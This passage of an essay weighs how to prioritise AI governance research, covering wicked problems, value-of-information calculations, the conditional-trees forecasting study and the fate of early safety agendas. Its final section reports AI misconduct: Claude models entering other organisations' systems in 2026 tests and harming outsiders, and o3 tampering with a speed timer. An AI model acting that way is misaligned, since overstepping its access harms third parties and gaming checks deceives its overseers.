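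"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" lists ten properties of wicked problems, of which two matter most here. The first is that nobody can state the problem fully before thinking about solutions, because the information needed depends on the solution one has in mind. For example, a minister who wants to respond to job losses from AI with retraining needs to know which skills employers want. One who favours income support needs to know about household budgets, and one who wants to slow the spread of AI needs to know how firms decide to adopt it. Collecting all the information that might be relevant would require listing every conceivable solution in advance.

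The second property of wicked problems is that they have no stopping rule. Someone solving an equation can see when it is solved, but a planner could always do a little more and stops because time or money has run out.

Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* says the first property sounds incredible but is "in fact treatable". One way to treat it is to consider only the options available to a particular decision-maker. For instance, researchers can compare the three kinds of tracking in the draft Chip Security Act and estimate how much smuggling each would detect for a given cost. But this comparison would leave out other options, such as changing which chips need an export licence.

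Rittel and Webber also claimed that policies can't be "meaningfully correct or false". This is convincing when people disagree about aims, as they do about whether slower adoption of AI in law firms would be good, but less so when they share an aim and disagree about facts. For example, if a government pays for a training programme to get people into work, and a large trial finds no effect on employment, the government was wrong about the programme.

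Their argument also applies to some alignment research. No test can show that a cleaning robot will never damage anything its owner cares about, so an engineer working on side effects has to decide when the robot is safe enough, much as a planner does.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theory offers a stopping rule of its own. The value of information is the expected payoff of deciding after learning the answer, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of action *a* when the facts are *s*, a certain answer is worth

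E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

The decision-maker chooses after learning the facts in the first term and before learning them in the second. A further study is worth commissioning only if its value exceeds its cost.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a risk is real and can either mandate audits or wait. The payoffs here are invented:

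| | Risk is real (0.4) | Risk is not real (0.6) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate audits | 10 | −4 | 1.6 |
| Wait | −10 | 0 | −4 |

Without more information, the regulator should mandate audits, for an expected payoff of 1.6. A regulator who knew whether the risk was real would mandate audits if it was and wait if it wasn't, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Knowing this for certain is therefore worth 4 − 1.6 = 2.4.

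That holds only if the answer arrives before the decision and the regulator uses it. If the chance of both is one in four, the answer is worth 0.6. A study that costs the equivalent of 1 is then not worth doing, although it would be if the regulator were certain to use the answer in time. A researcher could raise the study's value more by finishing before the deadline or getting to know the regulator's staff than by making an already reliable answer slightly more reliable.

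The value of an answer also depends on the regulator's starting view. At a probability of 0.9, audits are already the right choice nine times in ten, so perfect knowledge would raise the expected payoff only from 8.6 to 9, a gain of 0.4. An answer is worth most, about 3.3, at a probability of one in six, where both options have the same expected payoff.

Most studies don't give certain answers. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whether or not the risk is real. A finding of no risk then lowers the probability of the risk from 40% to about 14%. This is just below one in six, so the regulator waits instead of mandating audits, and the study is worth 0.32. If the study is right only 70% of the time, the same finding lowers the probability to about 22%. The regulator then mandates audits whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing for this decision.

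A theorem in technical alignment stays true from year to year, so it has more than one chance to be useful. If it has a one-in-four chance of being useful to somebody each year, independently of other years, the chance that it helps at least once in five years is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. Governance research that applies only to this year's vote has one chance. Some governance research also lasts, since a good study of how auditors stay independent could inform many laws.

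The calculation doesn't fully answer Rittel and Webber, because somebody has to choose the payoffs. A company that would pay for the audits might put the cost of needless ones at 12 instead of 4. Audits would then still be slightly better than waiting, at −3.2 compared with −4, but a certain answer would be worth 7.2 to the company, three times as much as to the regulator. The company and the regulator could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to pay for the study.

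### Finding questions that would change a forecast

All this assumes that someone has already chosen a question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests a way of finding questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The interviewee then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate a good deal, and gave a new estimate for each. Later events could depend on earlier ones, so the answers formed a branching diagram, or conditional tree. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone who supplied one of the most valuable questions.

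The researchers turned these events into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one. The researchers used these judgements, along with rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. In the final comparison, they judged 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold.

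McCaslin and colleagues also call their measure "value of information", but it is the amount by which a person expects the answer to change their forecast, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, and doesn't measure payoffs. An event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. The researchers expressed the scores as the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average.

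| Question | Where it came from | Average share of superforecasters' uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years before 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will OpenAI's "superalignment" project succeed? | Websites | 0.28% |
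| Will an AI pass the Turing test set out in a well-known bet? | Websites | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every question from the websites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). Among those due later, they were 11 times as informative, but this difference could more easily have been due to chance because there were so few people and questions (*p* = 0.10).

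The ten questions from forecasting websites were a fairly weak baseline, because people on those sites choose questions they find interesting or important, and nobody had selected these ten for what they would reveal about extinction. One person's strong opinion could also raise an average a lot, and every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it. The screening was unreliable too. As a check, the researchers had included a question picked at random from those that had scored badly, about AI systems making purchases on their own. A separate group of experts later ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

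Those 11 experts put the chance of extinction at 16.8% on average, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. The groups also differed about what would change their minds. Learning whether aligned, human-level AI will exist by 2070 would remove 14.7% of the experts' uncertainty but only 0.37% of the superforecasters'. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar division: people worried about AI cared most about progress in alignment research, while sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive and wanted to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated. This only weakly confirms the pattern, because the eight superforecasters had taken part in that project too. But if the pattern is real, an agenda meant to persuade sceptical officials should contain different questions from one meant to guide people who are already worried.

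A question can also score well on this measure and be useless for a decision. The study that was right 70% of the time would remove about 12% of the regulator's uncertainty, nearly twice the superforecasters' highest score, but it could not change what the regulator did. The method is good for finding out what people really disagree about, but choosing research for a particular official also requires asking at what probability that official would act differently.

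The process took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews to conduct and 75 questions to write. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that yield one or two questions each, and perhaps using language models for part of the work. They also propose checking, as questions are settled in 2030, whether people change their forecasts as much as they said they would. This matters because every score in the study depends on people correctly predicting their own reactions.

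### Long lists and priorities

Many governance agendas list dozens of questions without ranking them. A graduate student with two years, or a funder with money for three projects, can learn from such a list what people are wondering about but not where to begin. A long list is also hard to criticise, since almost any question about AI is worth asking if nobody has to say which other question it should replace.

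Dafoe deliberately left his 2018 agenda unranked. He was willing to tell an individual what to work on, but he thought the research community had a vast range of work to do and that people should specialise according to their comparative advantage, interest and insight. His simplest advice was to begin with the questions that "most grab you".

Diminishing returns are a good reason for researchers to work on different questions. Suppose the first researcher to take up the best question adds 10 units of value, and each one after that adds half as much. A second researcher would add 5 by joining the first, but 6 by starting on another question. If everyone followed one ranking from the top, they would crowd onto a few questions.

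But that is a reason to publish a ranking together with a count of who is working on what, rather than to leave the ranking out. Dafoe also gave criteria he could have used to make a rough ranking. He considered a question more tractable if a researcher could describe a well-defined strategy for it, tackle it in isolation, or reduce it to matters of fact. He thought researchers were more likely to neglect a question if the answer would not directly add to anyone's profit or power. He could have rated each section high or low on tractability and neglect, and noted which decision an answer would inform and when someone was likely to make that decision.

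Rankings go out of date. A careful ranking made in 2018 would have reflected that year's AI systems, which were good at board games and poor at common sense.

Some recent projects do set priorities. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes a method for choosing which policies deserve closer study before anyone pays for an expensive evaluation such as a randomised trial. Language models simulate how well each policy would reduce a harm, experts estimate its cost, and members of the public say which policies they want. Policymakers then decide how much weight to give each input. The simulations are doubtful because a language model can describe a plausible effect of an untried policy, but its description isn't evidence that the effect would occur. This matters less if the method only picks candidates for proper evaluation.

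The Unjournal's *AI economics & governance* does something similar for existing research. The Unjournal, which organises independent evaluations of papers, asks readers to rate how urgently each one needs evaluating on a five-step scale, and connects the papers to current policy debates. An official could use the results to decide which findings to have checked first. They would be less useful to a researcher choosing what to study next, because the list can't include questions nobody has written about.

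### What became of the early agendas

The distinction between technical problems with final solutions and governance questions with only temporary answers may not hold. If it did, some of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues published in 2016 should be solved by now. Two of those problems and two of Dafoe's questions are a small sample, but they suggest a different pattern.

The problem of negative side effects was how to stop a robot from breaking a vase while doing something else. By 2018 Dafoe could cite a proposal by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues called relative reachability. The robot loses points if its actions make it harder to reach situations it could have reached by standing still. It loses many points for breaking a vase, because no later action can restore the intact vase, but few for moving a chair, which it can move back. If a person moves the chair, the robot has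 no reason to interfere.

Penalising change works in a simulated room with a few hundred possible arrangements. A real office has far too many to list, and most differences between them don't matter to anyone. Developers of AI agents now rely more on training a model to recognise what people would object to, and on limiting which files and networks it can use. These measures often fail too. The Claude models that entered other organisations' systems during tests in 2026 harmed outsiders while pursuing an assigned task, which is a side effect in much the same sense as the vase. Researchers have moved from writing a penalty for change to trying to get a model to judge what it is allowed to do.

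Reward hacking has persisted in a more recognisable form. In 2018 Dafoe's examples included a boat-racing AI that drove in circles to collect points and a tic-tac-toe program that beat its rivals by making them run out of memory. He described these as accidents that happen because a system is "too clever", and correctly expected more of them as AI improved. In June 2025 METR, a group that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, had tampered with the timer that measured the program's speed. Researchers have found many ways to catch particular tricks, but a more capable model can find new ones.

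Both problems remain open because the systems changed, and shifts in what society wants had little to do with it. A method for controlling a particular kind of AI system can become outdated when AI systems change, and much of the 2016 agenda called for such methods.

One of Dafoe's governance questions, how performance increases with training time, data and computing power, is now closer to settled. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls smoothly as a power of the computing power used in training. Their exponent was about 0.05, so ten times as much computing power lowers loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should use smaller models and more data for the same amount of computing power than the earlier study had implied, but loss still fell in a regular pattern.

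Dafoe had warned that extrapolating such a trend works best when one can trust it to continue and can connect it to outcomes that matter. Kaplan's work went a long way towards meeting the first condition. The second is still a problem, because loss doesn't directly show when a model could replace an engineer or help with a cyberattack. So technical researchers, most of them at AI companies, have answered the part of a governance question that they could measure, but not the part a legislator would care about most.

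Dafoe's question about state control is now partly out of date. In 2018, when most basic AI research was open, he asked under what circumstances governments might treat it as a national security matter and how it might become closed. Companies have since closed much of it themselves; when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, for example, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. Governments also acted before anyone had a good theory of when they would. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in 2026 it obtained voluntary commitments from six companies on how they control their models.

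A researcher who had predicted those steps in 2018 could have helped officials prepare for them. The same prediction would have little practical use today, though historians might want to know why the steps came when they did. Dafoe also asked when the state should become involved, and that question is still open. MIRI and the current American administration, for example, answer it very differently.
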